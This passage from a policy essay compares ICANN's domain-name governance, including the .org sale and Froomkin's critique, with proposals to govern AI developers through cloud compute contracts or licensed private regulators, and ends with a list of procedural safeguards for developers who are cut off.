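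Mok replied in the comments on 7 March that Bekele had misread the article, which had argued against using ICANN as a model. He accepted that civil society's role in ICANN was imperfect, but said that ICANN had at least included civil society from the start, unlike AI governance. He drew the lesson that more groups should take part in decisions about AI. Five days later Bekele pointed to a July 2024 post in which Mok had called ICANN a "potential model", but acknowledged that Mok's view might have changed.

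Mok and Bekele disagree less than their exchange suggests, because Mok is mostly concerned with who takes part before a decision, and Bekele with what happens to people who successfully challenge one. A cloud scheme could have a broad advisory council and still leave a wrongly suspended developer without access to chips.

In September, Bekele repeated the argument in CircleID's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation*, warning applicants in the current round that "Process cannot become the remedy for the failure of process." She has a personal stake, and her cases don't prove that the winners deserved the domains. Courts that overturn a government agency's decision also often send it back, because an unfair procedure can still have reached the right result. Her criticism is strongest where the second decision comes years later, or where the same board makes it with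 no deadline.

### The sale of .org

Public Interest Registry, which runs .org, belongs to the Internet Society, a nonprofit. In June 2019 ICANN renewed the .org agreement without its old limits on price increases, although most of the thousands of public comments opposed the change. That November the Internet Society announced it would sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion.

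Registrants had no vote on the sale, and many were charities that feared higher prices or pressure to censor their websites. But the registry agreement required ICANN's consent to a change of control. Ethos tried to win support by offering to limit price increases to an average of 10% a year for eight years and to create a council to protect free expression. In April 2020 California's attorney general, who supervises nonprofits in the state, urged ICANN to reject the sale. The board rejected it on 30 April. It objected to replacing a nonprofit owner with a for-profit one that answered to investors, and to the $360 million of debt the registry would have taken on.

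This was a success for public-interest control, but it depended on more than the contract. ICANN acted after months of protest and a letter from an official with legal authority over it. Ethos complained that the decision set a dangerous precedent, and it had some reason to worry about how much discretion ICANN had used. The agreement barred ICANN from withholding consent unreasonably but didn't explain how to weigh charities' interests against an owner's right to sell.

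The .web agreement has a similar consent clause with some gaps. If the buyer already runs another domain and complies with that domain's contract, the agreement treats ICANN as having consented unless it objects within ten days. ICANN also can't undo a completed sale, although it can end the agreement if it reasonably refused consent.

The registrar Namecheap challenged the removal of the price limits in a separate review, and Bekele reports that it won on transparency. An ICANN committee still recommended keeping the .org and .info agreements without price controls, according to ICANN's *Approved Resolutions* (2024) for November. ICANN could therefore stop a sale that would have given .org a new owner, but there was still no limit on what the existing owner could charge registrants.

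A cloud scheme might need similar consent for a change of control over a provider or frontier developer, since a new owner could weaken its security or safety policy. The rule-setter should publish its criteria before any sale is proposed. Otherwise, buyers won't know what they have to prove, and a government could block a sale for political reasons while citing safety.

### Government by private contract

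Froomkin saw ICANN as a way for the US government to avoid the legal limits on its power. An American agency normally needs authority from Congress to write a binding rule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, it must usually publish a proposal, consider comments and defend the rule in court if someone challenges it. In 1998, the Commerce Department dropped its plan for a binding rule on domain names and issued the White Paper instead, leaving ICANN to impose requirements such as trademark arbitration.

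He argued that the arrangement was unlawful whether or not ICANN was independent. If ICANN was carrying out the government's wishes, the government was making rules without following the Act. If it was independent, the government had handed public power to a private company, which the Constitution restricts. He also warned that officials might copy the arrangement in other fields.

No court overturned the arrangement, and the government gave up its remaining oversight in 2016. But a cloud scheme could revive the problem if officials privately urged Amazon, Microsoft and Google to adopt the same conditions for AI developers. Those conditions could work like a regulation, even though nobody had voted for them and courts could not easily review them.

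ICANN's defenders can reply that a public alternative would have been worse. Negotiating a treaty takes years, and a treaty binds only the countries that ratify it. The White Paper argued that a private body would be more flexible and could keep up with changes in the internet. ICANN's contracts now bind registries and registrars in many countries to the same terms, without each legislature having to pass the same law.

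This defence is stronger for domain names than for AI, because even governments that distrust ICANN have a reason to want a single root. Countries disagree much more about which AI models are dangerous and who should have them. Contracts with American cloud providers would reach foreign developers quickly, but those developers and their governments could fairly object that they had no say. The difficulty of negotiating a treaty is also a poor reason for a government to avoid its own legislature when it has the power to legislate.

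### If a government asks for a cut-off

Suppose American officials ask Amazon to stop serving a developer whose new model they consider dangerous. The developer could sue Amazon for breach of contract, but Amazon's standard agreement has long allowed the company to terminate immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". A large developer may have negotiated better protection. Even then, a court might refuse to restore the service during the case, as happened to Parler.

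The developer could instead challenge the government. Congress has exempted most decisions made under export-control law from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the Act's provisions on judicial review. If officials had acted under that law, the developer could still argue that they had exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

An informal request may be even harder to challenge. In *NRA v. Vullo* in 2024, the US Supreme Court held that officials can't coerce private companies into punishing speech the government dislikes. A month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the court ruled that people who said officials had pressed social networks to remove their posts couldn't sue, because they hadn't shown a clear enough link between the pressure and the removals. A developer would face the same problem if Amazon said it had made its own decision about safety. The developer would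 also have to show that the cut-off was aimed at speech, which is uncertain in a dispute about dangerous abilities.

Under the .web agreement, ICANN may carry out an order from a court with jurisdiction without breaching the contract, but that protection doesn't cover informal requests. A cloud contract could likewise protect a provider that obeys a formal order, but leave it liable if it cuts off a developer at an official's informal request. The provider would keep its own power to suspend a workload in an emergency.

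### Ball's licensed private regulators

Ball instead proposes that a legislature create a commission to license several private regulators, each independent of the AI industry. A developer could choose one, accept its safety and security standards, and submit to an audit every year. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm users caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

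Ball expects competition to keep costs down and encourage better ways of checking developers. But developers might all choose the most lenient regulator. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, which would remove the protection from every developer that regulator had certified. Ball calls this a "blunt instrument". A careful developer could lose its protection because another client of the same regulator had caused a disaster.

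| | ICANN | Ball's proposal | Cloud-as-registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Contracts and control of the root | A statute | A statute, licence or contract |
| Can a company stay out? | Only by giving up its place in the root | Yes | Only by finding computing power elsewhere |
| Who writes the detailed rules? | ICANN, with its community | Competing private regulators | One rule-setter |
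| Main penalty | Loss of the registry | Loss of protection from lawsuits | Loss of computing power |

Ball's proposal answers much of Froomkin's criticism, because a legislature would openly grant the power and a public body could take it away. Private regulators could also update their technical standards without waiting for a vote like ICANN's. But the proposal doesn't outline an appeal for a developer that loses its certification. That matters less than it would in a cloud scheme, since the developer could keep operating and defend itself in court like any other company. The weakness is that a reckless developer, or one that isn't worried about lawsuits, could choose not to seek certification.

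Ball also doubts that control over computing power could support a broad system for governing AI within the United States. He worries most about monitoring built into chips, which he says would create a security weakness and might let the government watch what people compute. These are good reasons to avoid such monitoring, but they are weaker arguments against identity checks, billing records and contract terms. Ball accepts that some rules for data centres are practical, such as requiring strong cybersecurity in return for faster building permits.

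### Minimum safeguards

A private regulator that can only remove a benefit might manage with an informal appeal. A cloud rule-setter that could stop a company's work would need stronger protections, and the disputes over .web, .name and .org suggest at least four:

- *Notice.* Developers should hear about a new condition before it takes effect and about an alleged breach before they lose service. Thirty days would be reasonable in ordinary cases. In an emergency, notice could come at the same time as the suspension.
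- *Reasons.* The developer should receive a written decision that identifies the condition it broke, the evidence against it and any government request behind the decision. If some of the evidence has to stay secret, the person hearing the appeal should still see all of it.
- *A neutral appeal.* Developers should be able to appeal even if they have no contract with the rule-setter. The reviewer should have no financial interest in the provider, the developer or its competitors, and should decide within days whether service can safely resume during the case. It should also be able to order restoration and compensation. If it sends a decision back, it should set a deadline for the new one.
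- *Limits on subject matter.* Neither a temporary rule nor a private deal with one provider should be able to extend the contract's list of permitted subjects. Adding a subject should require a public process in which developers take part.
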